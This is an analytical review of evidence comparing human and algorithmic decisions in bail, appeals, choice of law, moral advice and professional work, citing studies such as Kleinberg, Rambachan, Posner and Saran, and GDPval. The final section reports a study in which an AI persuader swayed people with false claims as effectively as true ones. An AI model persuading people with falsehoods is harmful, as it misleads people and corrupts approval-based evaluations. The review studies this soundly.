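In each of these cases a better measure would help. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that for some decisions this is not enough. They discuss systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight important examples, including COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. They make seven objections:

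- **Prediction and action differ.** Knowing that a defendant will probably miss a court date doesn't show whether to jail him or send him a text message the day before.
- **The target differs from the goal.** Police record arrests, for example, and not crimes.
- **The data differ from the people affected.** Courts, for instance, learn how defendants behave on release only if a judge released them.
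- **Lives are hard to predict.** More data and better methods often bring only small gains.
- **Performance differs between groups.** Developers often can't fix this by adjusting the program.
- **People can't easily challenge the result.** Giving them a proper way to do so takes away much of the saving that made the program attractive.
- **People adapt.** Once applicants know what a program rewards, they can supply it without becoming better candidates.

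Wang and her colleagues found that these objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. Their argument is about predicting people's futures, so it has little bearing on driverless cars or programs that detect existing tumours.

Human decisions rest on proxies too. A recruiter who wants diligent staff looks at degrees, and a judge who worries about flight looks at whether the defendant has a job. In Obermeyer's study, doctors who could choose which patients to enrol corrected only a small part of the program's bias, far less than a program with a better target would have. People also rarely check how their decisions turn out. A recruiter almost never learns how the candidates she rejected did elsewhere.

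In the *New York Times* in 2019, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, compared bias in the health program with bias in hiring. To show that employers discriminated, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent out thousands of invented job applications with typically Black or typically white names. Showing that the health program was biased took much less effort once he had the data, and correcting it was easier than changing the minds of thousands of employers. Someone can look up a program's target and replace it, but a recruiter may not know what she is selecting for.

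This is a good reply to anyone who would return each decision to an official whose work nobody measures. It is less effective against Wang and her colleagues, for two reasons. First, most such programs are proprietary, so outsiders can inspect them only if the owners allow it, and Obermeyer's access was unusual. Second, the health program was already influencing the care of millions of people before anyone published the effects of its target.

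An official's discretion is also not the only alternative to a program. A court could send every defendant a reminder, which requires no prediction. A city with 200 apprenticeships and 500 suitable applicants could hold a lottery. If a cheap measure helps everybody, predicting who needs it most may be a waste of effort, whether a person or a program does it. When places are scarce and some people clearly need them more, as with intensive nursing care, someone has to choose. The fair comparison is then between the program's proxy and the one people would use without it.

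### Who says what a decision is for

The decisions discussed so far each had a purpose that most people would accept, but often the people involved want different things. An insurer may want the extra care to reduce its bills, doctors may want it to go to the sickest patients, and patients may want it to go to whoever would gain most. The makers of the health program effectively sided with the insurer by choosing cost as the target. They may not have noticed that they were taking a side, which Alexandrova would call inattention.

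The parties may not have to settle their disagreement completely. Suppose a hospital tries three ways of filling 100 places on its programme and records the results that each party cares about.

| Who or what chooses | Money saved | Chronic conditions per patient chosen | Emergency admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts cost | $500,000 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Program that predicts illness | $400,000 | 4.8 | 25 |
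| Doctors | $300,000 | 4.2 | 22 |

The program that predicts illness dominates the doctors, so all three parties can prefer it to them, but they still disagree about which of the two programs is better. The one that predicts illness prevents five more emergency admissions but saves $100,000 less. An insurer that cares only about money and admissions would prefer the other program only if it thinks preventing an admission is worth less than $20,000, on top of what the admission would have cost. It may be willing to defend that figure, but it now has to do so openly.

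Someone must then have the authority to choose what a decision is for. A bank lending its own money can largely choose for itself, within the law. A public agency has less freedom, because legislators have usually said what its decisions are for. But they often name several purposes without ranking them. Criminal sentences, for example, are supposed to punish, deter, protect the public and help offenders reform. A program that predicts reoffending is relevant to protecting the public but is little help in deciding what punishment someone deserves. A court that ranks judges and programs by how well they predict reoffending has therefore changed what a sentence is for without the legislature's approval.

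The people whom a decision affects also have a claim to be heard. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose that rotating panels of affected people and experts from several fields investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions. They give the example of the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people with experience of bail decisions to speak at conferences for researchers studying bail algorithms. Patients on a panel might have told the health program's makers that many of their neighbours were ill but rarely saw a doctor, which made cost a poor target. But a panel can't speak for everyone, because its members may disagree and people with time to attend meetings may want different things from people without it.

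Whoever builds the test often chooses the outcome it measures. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks shape which systems developers build and which ones the public trusts, and that well-funded companies and elite Western institutions have far too much influence over those benchmarks. They mention FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose funding by OpenAI became public only when OpenAI announced its results on it. They describe the whole practice of benchmarking as a form of oppression, which is harder to accept because smaller laboratories also use public benchmarks to show that they can compete. Their narrower point about influence seems right, though. A company that sells a decision program should not be the only one to choose the outcome used to judge whether the program is better than the people it would replace.

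## Are human departures from a rule or a prediction errors?

Suppose a judge releases a man whom a program rates as very likely to miss his court date. She may have misjudged him, or she may have heard his mother promise to drive him to court, which isn't in the program's data. She may also agree that he probably won't turn up, but think that jailing him over a stolen bicycle would be worse than a missed hearing. Only the misjudgement is clearly an error, but all three cases look the same in a table that compares her decisions with the program's.

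Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by studying bail hearings, where they judge decisions against a later event such as whether the defendant returns to court, and appeals, where they use a legal rule.

### Bail in New York City

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict, mainly from the current charge and criminal record, whether each defendant would miss court if released. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only that risk, so a good prediction was unusually close to a good decision.

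Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. In simulations, a court that followed the program's ranking could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, which New York's judges were supposed to prevent.

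These gains are hard to verify because a court learns whether a defendant turns up only if a judge released him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. If a program would have refused someone whom the loan officers accepted, he could check whether that person repaid. If the program would have accepted someone whom they refused, there was no loan to check. The lender could therefore see which loans it should have refused but not which it should have made, and wrongly refusing a loan mainly harms the applicant.

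Kleinberg and his colleagues partly got around the problem because some New York judges are much more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. The researchers can have the program pick the 100 it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 900 and count them as jailed. Because all 900 were released, the researchers know which of them missed court. If 45 of those 100 did, then only 90 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 110 of the 800 the strict judge released.

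The real comparison used this method and also favoured the program. But the 90 in this example reflects both the lenient judge's decisions and the program's, since she had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons that only someone in the courtroom could see. The method also tests only what happens when a program makes a lenient judge stricter. The headline gains involve releasing some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved.

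Judges may also have been pursuing goals that the program didn't account for. A judge who worries about violence might jail a man who would come to court reliably but might attack his wife. Leaving such goals out of a comparison can bias it, which Kleinberg and his colleagues call omitted-payoff bias. They checked for the goals they thought most likely. Ranking defendants by the program's predictions reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could have done so while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. So neither preventing violence nor reducing racial disparities explains why the judges did worse. But the checks cover only what courts record, and a judge may have released someone to keep him from losing his job or to keep his children out of care.

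Kleinberg and his colleagues also built a program that imitated the judges, much as the psychologists Dawes described had built formulas that imitated experts. The program did better than the judges. If the judges had been making good use of what they saw in the courtroom, a program without that information should have done worse. The researchers concluded that on average these influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, added more noise than information, though a few judges may still read people well.

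### Finding mistakes without knowing a judge's preferences

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) looks for mistakes that no preference or private information could explain. He also studied New York bail decisions, but objects that Kleinberg and his colleagues pooled the judges. Their conclusions therefore depend on the assumption that all judges have the same aims, apply them in the same way to every defendant and learn the same amount in the courtroom. Rambachan tests each judge separately and allows all three to vary.

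A pattern of decisions can't prove that a judge made mistakes unless we assume something about what the judge cares about. A judge who jails shoplifters and releases people who have skipped court ten times might have assessed the risk correctly but hate shoplifting. Rambachan therefore assumes that certain facts about a defendant matter to the judge only as evidence of risk, which economists call an exclusion restriction. In one version, a judge may treat Black and white defendants differently out of prejudice, but a record of missed court dates affects her decision only by changing how likely she thinks the defendant is to miss another.

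Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a strict judge and 1,000 to a lenient one. All have clean records and are of the same race. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 40 miss court, and jails 200. The lenient judge releases 950, of whom 55 miss court, and jails 50. Even if all 50 would have missed court if released, the total for the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants would be 105. Because the assignment was random, the total for the strict judge's 1,000 should also be at most about 105. Since 40 of the people she released missed court, at most about 65 of the 200 she jailed, or 32.5%, would have missed court if released.

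Now suppose the strict judge also released 300 defendants of the same race who had missed court before, and 135 of them (45%) missed it again. The defendants with clean records whom she jailed would have missed it at most 32.5% of the time. Whether she hates jailing people or hates missed hearings, she should have jailed some of the first group and released some of the second instead. Private information doesn't excuse her either. If she had any, she would have used it to release the most reliable people with bad records and jail the least reliable people with clean ones, yet those she released still missed court more often than those she jailed would have.

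By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. The other judges may have made such mistakes too, because the test can't detect a mistake that some preference might explain. In a 2022 working-paper version of the study, Rambachan explains that the mistakes were mostly about defendants at the extremes. The judges did not distinguish sharply enough between people whose records made them obviously safe and those whose records made them obviously risky.

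A defender of the judges would have to dispute the assumption about what judges care about. Perhaps a judge thinks a clean record makes a serious charge more shocking, or jails a first offender briefly to frighten him. These reasons would be legally dubious in New York, but they wouldn't be mistakes about risk. Rambachan repeated the test under a range of assumptions and still found mistakes, which makes such defences less plausible but doesn't rule them all out.

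He also estimated what would happen if a program replaced these judges, scoring the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and people jailed. When the program made only their decisions about the most and least risky defendants, the results were at least as good as before at every weighting, and up to 20% better even on the most pessimistic estimate of how newly released people would behave. When it made all their decisions, the result depended on the weights, and at some weightings it was up to 25% worse on the same pessimistic estimate. So a judge who makes provable mistakes about some defendants may still decide the other cases better than the program would.

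### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The New York studies compare judges with programs that nobody used in the hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of a program in actual use, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA scores an arrested person's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. Another formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets people go home without paying a deposit.

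In Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge made the decision in every case. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 first arrests.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
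| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cases in which they disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing it, but did not become more accurate. Ben-Michael and his colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed one. Seeing the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error. The researchers found no clear sign that the judge was right to override the PSA, so good overrides don't explain the lack of improvement.

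They also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendations. The PSA was a good deal harsher than the judge, recommending bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Again, nobody knows how people would have behaved if the judge had not imposed bail on them, but random assignment and the cases where the judge and the PSA agreed limit the possibilities.

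A rough calculation from the first column shows how. Suppose that a quarter of the 195 people whom the judge released against the PSA's recommendation were arrested for a new crime, which is about the rate in the whole sample. The PSA would have been right about 49 of them and wrong about 146, so it would have made 97 more errors than the judge. We don't know how many of the 89 people on whom only the judge wanted to impose bail would have committed new crimes. If all of them would have, the PSA would have made another 89 errors. If none would have, it would have made 89 fewer. The PSA would therefore have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge in 943 cases, and chance could explain a difference as small as 8.

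The published estimates, which use both columns, follow the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail, with no significant difference in the number of released people who committed new crimes. If the two errors count equally, the comparison is inconclusive. The judge is clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. The researchers tried weighting each error up to 100 times as heavily as the other and found no weighting at which the PSA was clearly better. Their summary that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is therefore fair if one considers unnecessary bail the more serious error, but too strong otherwise.

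The trial is better evidence about this particular recommendation than about skill. The county could set the formula to recommend bail less often, and Feng and his colleagues showed with doctors that comparing decisions made at different cut-offs mixes differences in skill with differences in caution. Kleinberg and his colleagues compared judges and program at the same jailing rate, and they trained their program on hundreds of thousands of cases, while the PSA adds up a few facts. Their program could well be better than New York's judges even though the PSA is no better than a judge in Wisconsin.

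Ben-Michael and his colleagues concluded from the data that a judge should see the PSA only when its scores for missing court and new crime are fairly high and it also predicts violence. Rambachan likewise found that programs could help most at the extremes of risk. In Wisconsin, though, showing the PSA selectively would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same facts and asked it to choose between bail and release. It was harsher than the judge and imposed substantially more unnecessary bail in every group they examined. Better models have since replaced it, and giving a language model a few facts from a criminal record is a poor test of what it could do with a whole case file. Still, a more general model won't necessarily be more lenient or more accurate than a simple score.

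All these results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and his colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They also define a correct decision narrowly. If a defendant would commit a new crime after release on a signature bond, imposing bail counts as correct, even if he would pay the bail and commit the same crime.

### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

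Researchers studying bail decisions can at least check whether released defendants return to court. An appeal on a point of law has no such outcome to check, so researchers usually score judges against the law itself.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeating an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had conducted with 31 US federal judges and published in 2016. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. The researchers varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question. About eight judges decided each of the four resulting versions.

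A formalist judge, who decides by applying legal rules and nothing else, should respond to the precedent and ignore how likeable the defendant is. GPT-4o did this, as did law students in the same experiment. The federal judges responded to sympathy but not detectably to precedent. Posner and Saran, who call GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge", tried several wordings of their instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

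Only eight judges saw each version, so the experiment can't show that precedent has no effect on judges. The precedent was also weak, so a judge who gave it little weight wasn't necessarily ignoring the law. The effect of sympathy is harder to justify, because Spamann and Klöhn chose facts about the defendant that had no bearing on the legal question.

A *Washington Post* article, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the result could show either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing. That suggestion seems hasty, because sympathy could lead judges to a better result in one case and a worse one in the next, and the experiment doesn't show which results were better.

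### Which state's law applies

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is about choosing which state's law applies to a dispute between people from different states. A court must make this choice first, and the two laws may give different results. Some courts use a rule, such as applying the law of the state where an accident happened. Others use what lawyers call a standard, a looser test such as which state has the closest connection to the dispute.

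Press accounts report that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. "Correct" here means that the decision followed the state law that the court's own test selected, not that the result was fair or that a higher court would have upheld it. Where the test is a rule, correctness is fairly clear, because everyone can agree on where a car crashed. Where the test is looser, the researchers had to judge which state had the closest connection, so part of GPT-5's perfect score is agreement with their judgment.

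The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the looser test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even under the rule, they made errors, while GPT-5 made none. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, some judges made mistakes of fact or law.

If the judges were choosing between two states' laws, their 52% is about what they would have scored by tossing coins, and it is hard to see wisdom in that. Judges who set the law aside to reach a fairer result should mostly have favored whichever party they felt sorry for, but Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who ran the original experiment on the 61 judges, found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. Misreading the facts is an error rather than an exercise of discretion, and GPT-5 seems to have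 been better at this task.

The task was only one part of judging, though, and someone had already written out the facts. Tasioulas would add that GPT-5's results conformed to the law, but that this doesn't establish that it reached them by following the law. That distinction may not matter to a company that wants to know which state's law governs its contract.

### Law and justice in six experiments

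In many cases the law gives one answer and justice seems to require another. For example, a tenant may lose her home under the terms of her lease because a hospital stay made her rent two days late. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on how people and language models decide such cases. Katz and Zamir presented short written cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

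People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their stated reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents changed people's decisions but hardly affected the models'. Asking a model to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but it was still far more rigid than people.

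These models could consider justice and did so when told to, and their decisions depended almost entirely on the instruction. If a court used one of them, whoever wrote its instructions would decide thousands of conflicts between law and justice with a single sentence, probably without having any of the cases in mind. Cox's worry about settling too many hard cases at once applies fairly strongly here.

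The models also varied much less than people did when deciding the same case. Katz and Zamir think greater consistency is generally a virtue but has drawbacks. One drawback may be that when every judge evicts the tenant, there is no disagreement between courts to alert people to a problem with the rule.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may weigh law and justice together. A court could also write a better instruction, such as telling the model to follow the law unless the result would be grossly unfair. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide like a judge, which suggests that this may be difficult, but they were trying to reproduce a response to sympathy, which isn't the same as a concern for justice.

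### Formalist and realist readings

Legal realists reply to formalists that judges have never decided cases purely by applying rules. They think fairness, experience and social context also shape decisions, and many think this is good. A formalist and a realist can therefore accept all the results of these experiments and still disagree about who decided better.

| Result | Formalist reading | Realist reading |
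|---|---|---|
| Sympathy swayed the judges in the war-crimes appeal, and precedent swayed GPT-4o | The judges let an irrelevant fact affect the case | The judges responded to the person in front of them |
| Law students decided like GPT-4o | Students have not yet picked up judges' bad habits | Students have not yet learned when a rule should give way |
| Judges often chose the wrong state's law, and GPT-5 never did | The judges made mistakes | The technical test mattered less to them than the result |
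| Models told to follow the law ignored justice | They did what the law requires | They missed half of the job |

Posner leans towards the realist side. In his lecture he pointed out that students, like AI, apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He suggests that if people become less formalist as they gain experience, the change is probably part of becoming a good judge. This is some evidence for the realist view, but experience also makes people overconfident and fond of shortcuts. And students have an incentive to follow precedent, since their professors mark them on it.

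The realist reading also works better for trial judges' sentencing than for appeal rulings on points of law. A light sentence for a remorseful man mainly affects him and his victims. An appeal ruling on a point of law also applies to later defendants, so sympathy for one defendant is a poor basis for it. If the judges in the war-crimes case read the law generously because they liked the defendant, a later court would have to apply the same reading to a defendant nobody likes, or find an excuse not to.

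Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them, because human judgement has a unique value that AI by its nature can't reproduce. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it showed only that one model did not respond to sympathy, and formalists and realists dispute whether responding to sympathy is valuable.

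Posner gave further reasons in the lecture for doubting that AI will replace judges. Courts belong to a complex system of institutions and respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. AI also learns from what he calls the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, rather than from whatever actually led to their decisions. A formalist might see this as an advantage. If judges publish the reasons they think ought to decide cases, a model that has learned only those reasons may come closer to the judges' own ideal than they do.

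Sometimes both sides can get what they want, because people can choose the kind of decider they need. Posner thinks AI may take hold in private arbitration before it does in courts, and mentions a system that the American Arbitration Association has developed. Two companies that want a quick, predictable reading of their contract have good reason to choose a formalist, but parents in a custody dispute probably don't.

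For cases that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Like the preferences Tasioulas defends, this one is about who should answer for a decision. Neither experiment counts against it, because it doesn't depend on human judges reaching better results.

### Evidence that could separate discretion from bias

Neither reading has to be true of every judge or departure, and researchers could do more to find out where each applies. They could start with the reasons judges give. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study explained their rulings in writing, discussing precedent and policy but not the facts about the defendant that had affected their decisions. Posner doubts that AI can reliably explain its own reasoning, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its decision, but the same was apparently true of these judges.

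Their silence is weak evidence against the realist reading. A judge who thought sympathy was a good reason could have said so, but judges know their opinions are supposed to be about law. Researchers could show judges the results afterwards and ask whether they would defend the influence of sympathy in public. They could also compare judges who have to write reasons with judges who don't, as Katz and Zamir did with their participants. If a departure disappears when judges have to justify it, they probably didn't think they had a good reason for it.

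Consistency is another clue. If sympathy for remorseful defendants is a principle, a judge should show it in all similar cases, regardless of the defendant's race or the time of day. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tested New York's judges for this kind of consistency. Comparing release rates by race isn't enough, because average risk may differ between the groups, and courts can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate each group's average risk. They attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to judges' unequal treatment of equally risky people. If judges released 75% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants, for instance, unequal treatment would account for four of the six percentage points.

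That is strong evidence that many departures from a risk-based standard were unjust, whether they came from prejudice, mistaken beliefs or reliance on facts that happen to differ by race. If judges passed such a test, that would be weaker evidence that their departures were wise, because judges who share a prejudice can all apply that prejudice consistently.

In the experiments with written cases, the judges and the models worked from the same materials, so private information can't explain why they disagreed. In a real courtroom, researchers can test whether a judge has useful private information by comparing her with a program at the same release rate. Suppose a program would release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and a judge who sees its advice releases 850. If she only wants fewer people in jail, the people she releases should miss court about as often as the 850 defendants the program ranks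 safest. If she has spotted reliable people whom the program underrates, hers should miss court less often. If defendants' clothes or manner misled her, hers should miss court more often. Researchers would still have to estimate how the people she jailed would have behaved, but lenient judges can help with that, as they did for Kleinberg and Rambachan.

A court could collect this evidence routinely by asking judges to note briefly why they departed from a program's advice (for example, "has a relative who will bring him"). It could then check whether people released for that reason came back to court more often than predicted from their records. If they did, the program should take that reason into account, and if they didn't, judges could stop relying on it.

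Later outcomes can't settle a judge's choice of goals in the same way. If a judge releases a risky man so that his children can stay with him, and he then misses court, she may still have been right, since she expected that he might. To assess her decision, someone would have to record what happened to the children. It is hard even to say what a researcher should record for the war-crimes appeal. Researchers could look at rules that judges have often resisted and check whether legislatures or higher courts later changed them. If they usually did, the departures would look more like good judgement than bias, although legislatures sometimes change good rules.

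## Can approval show that a decision is better?

Some judgments, such as the ruling in an appeal on a point of law or advice about whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful, have no later outcome that proves them right or wrong. Researchers who compare humans and AI on such decisions often ask people which answer they prefer, and treat the more popular source as the better decider. This method is practical because a panel can choose between two opinions without defining "better". Cox doubts that anyone can be sure what the word means in hard cases.

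### Volokh's panel of experts

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases. Ten experts, perhaps retired judges, read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Volokh would accept the program as a judge if its opinions persuaded the experts at least as often as the human judges' opinions did. He uses "persuade" to mean only leading a reader to agree, which takes no effort if the reader already leaned that way.

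The program would decide a case by writing the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result and then issuing the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Volokh therefore thinks that a program able to write good legal briefs has most of what it needs to be a judge. He would first have it draft opinions for human judges, and would let it decide cases itself only after judges had found that its drafts almost never needed changing.

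He chooses persuasion over correctness because people disagree about which rulings are fair, wise or correct, and a single expert may find several results defensible. A test of correctness would need an answer key that everyone accepted, and for many cases nobody could write one. But each expert can say whether an opinion convinced her, using whatever idea of correctness she thinks suits the case. Courts already work this way, since the side that persuades the judge wins even if nobody can prove that it should have.

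Volokh makes an exception for questions of fact, such as whether a witness is lying. For these, he would score the program and the judges on cases where the truth is known, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. This seems sensible, because a program might write a convincing explanation of why an honest witness was lying. But if experts can be convinced of something false about a witness, they can presumably be convinced of a bad reading of a statute too. Volokh could reply that a statute often has no single right reading.

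Volokh also expects retired judges to resist manipulation, since they have spent decades listening to skilled persuaders. He asks what more anyone could reasonably want if these judges accept an opinion's reasoning. It also matters whether they would have rejected an opinion for the other side. Suppose a program writes an opinion for each side in a dispute over a lease, and researchers randomly give one opinion to half of a large panel of experts and the other to the rest. If 85% accept the opinion for the landlord and 80% accept the one for the tenant, at least 65% of the experts would have accepted whichever they received. Their approval is then mostly evidence of good writing. Volokh's program would rule for the landlord, but the five-point lead might mean only that its opinion for the landlord was slightly better written.

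### Moral advice and professional work

Nobody has run Volokh's full contest, but researchers have made similar comparisons in other fields. Several used The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer 50 such questions and had 900 people rate its advice and Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters thought GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American reports that the researchers recruited the raters online and concluded that language models have "in some respects" reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

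These raters had no special knowledge of ethics, and GPT-4o might have seen some of Appiah's columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to avoid both problems. They used 20 letters that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. Their raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts (academics and clergy). None of the raters knew the source of the advice.

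The raters scored GPT-4 and Appiah about equally on a seven-point scale of usefulness. When they had to choose between two answers to the same letter, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time (59.6% for online raters, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for students). Only 11 experts made these choices, so the true rate at which experts prefer GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. These results are decent evidence that ordinary readers find the two about equally useful, but very weak evidence about what ethicists think.

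*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, from accountancy to journalism. Experienced professionals contributed real tasks from their jobs, which took an average of seven hours to complete. Other professionals in the same occupation then read the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. They spent over an hour on each comparison. In the tasks that OpenAI made public, graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Companies have released much stronger models since 2025, so this figure is a poor guide to current AI.

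Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. If one piece in every pair really is better, and graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each grader is right either about 82% or about 18% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71. The higher figure is more believable because of what people already know about professionals judging their own field, but agreement alone can't confirm it. Graders who share a taste for attractive slides will also agree more often without being right more often.

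Taste may have affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1, which came first overall, did especially well on appearance, such as page layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. An attractive layout matters in a sales presentation but hardly matters in a tax calculation, so an accounting firm might reasonably have preferred GPT-5. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from corrected mistakes.

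Some researchers now use AI models instead of people as graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses *GDPval*'s tasks but has an AI model choose between the AI's work and the expert's. Three such models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than *GDPval*'s human graders did, although the rates for models and humans come from different comparisons. This method replaces human approval with a model's, and someone still has to check that the model chooses the better work.

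| Comparison | Who judges | What they see | Do they bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volokh's proposed contest | Experts such as retired judges | Unlabelled opinions on the same cases | No |
| Dillion and colleagues | 900 people recruited online | Advice from GPT-4o and Appiah, without its source | No |
| Meincke and colleagues, first experiment | Online raters, business students, academics and clergy | One or two unlabelled answers to a letter | No |
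| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the same occupation | The request, its files and unlabelled work | No |

In every row, the judges don't have to live with the consequences of what they approve. An accountant who had to sign a tax return would probably check its sums more carefully than a grader who would never see the client. A reader can admire advice to confront a dishonest brother, but the person who wrote the letter has to deal with him afterwards. Researchers could ask letter-writers a year later whether the advice had helped. That would still measure approval, but from people who knew far more about the results.

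### Whether persuasiveness alone could raise ratings

An unusually persuasive decider might win these comparisons without deciding any better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which nearly 7,000 people exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader. AI changed people's views of UK policies by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI added about 21p to what people gave out of a £1 bonus, and talking to a fundraiser added about 7p.

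The persuaders argued for positions fixed in advance, so the AI didn't succeed by picking the right side. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people rated its arguments weaker.

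Accuracy made little difference, which should worry anyone who relies on ratings. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones and left people feeling that they had learned just as much. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also rated the AI above the fundraisers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, and found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Someone who has just been persuaded may give high marks for everything, including the thoughtfulness and trustworthiness that Dillion's raters were asked about.

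Volokh's contest might show less of this. A human judge has weeks to write an opinion, so the AI's speed would be no advantage, and the experts could read slowly and look up the cases cited. Hackenburg's participants were online volunteers, and the AI's lead over humans was smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). But that difference is modest, and a retired judge probably won't look up all 37 citations in an opinion. The organizers could have clerks check every citation first and tell the panel which ones were wrong.

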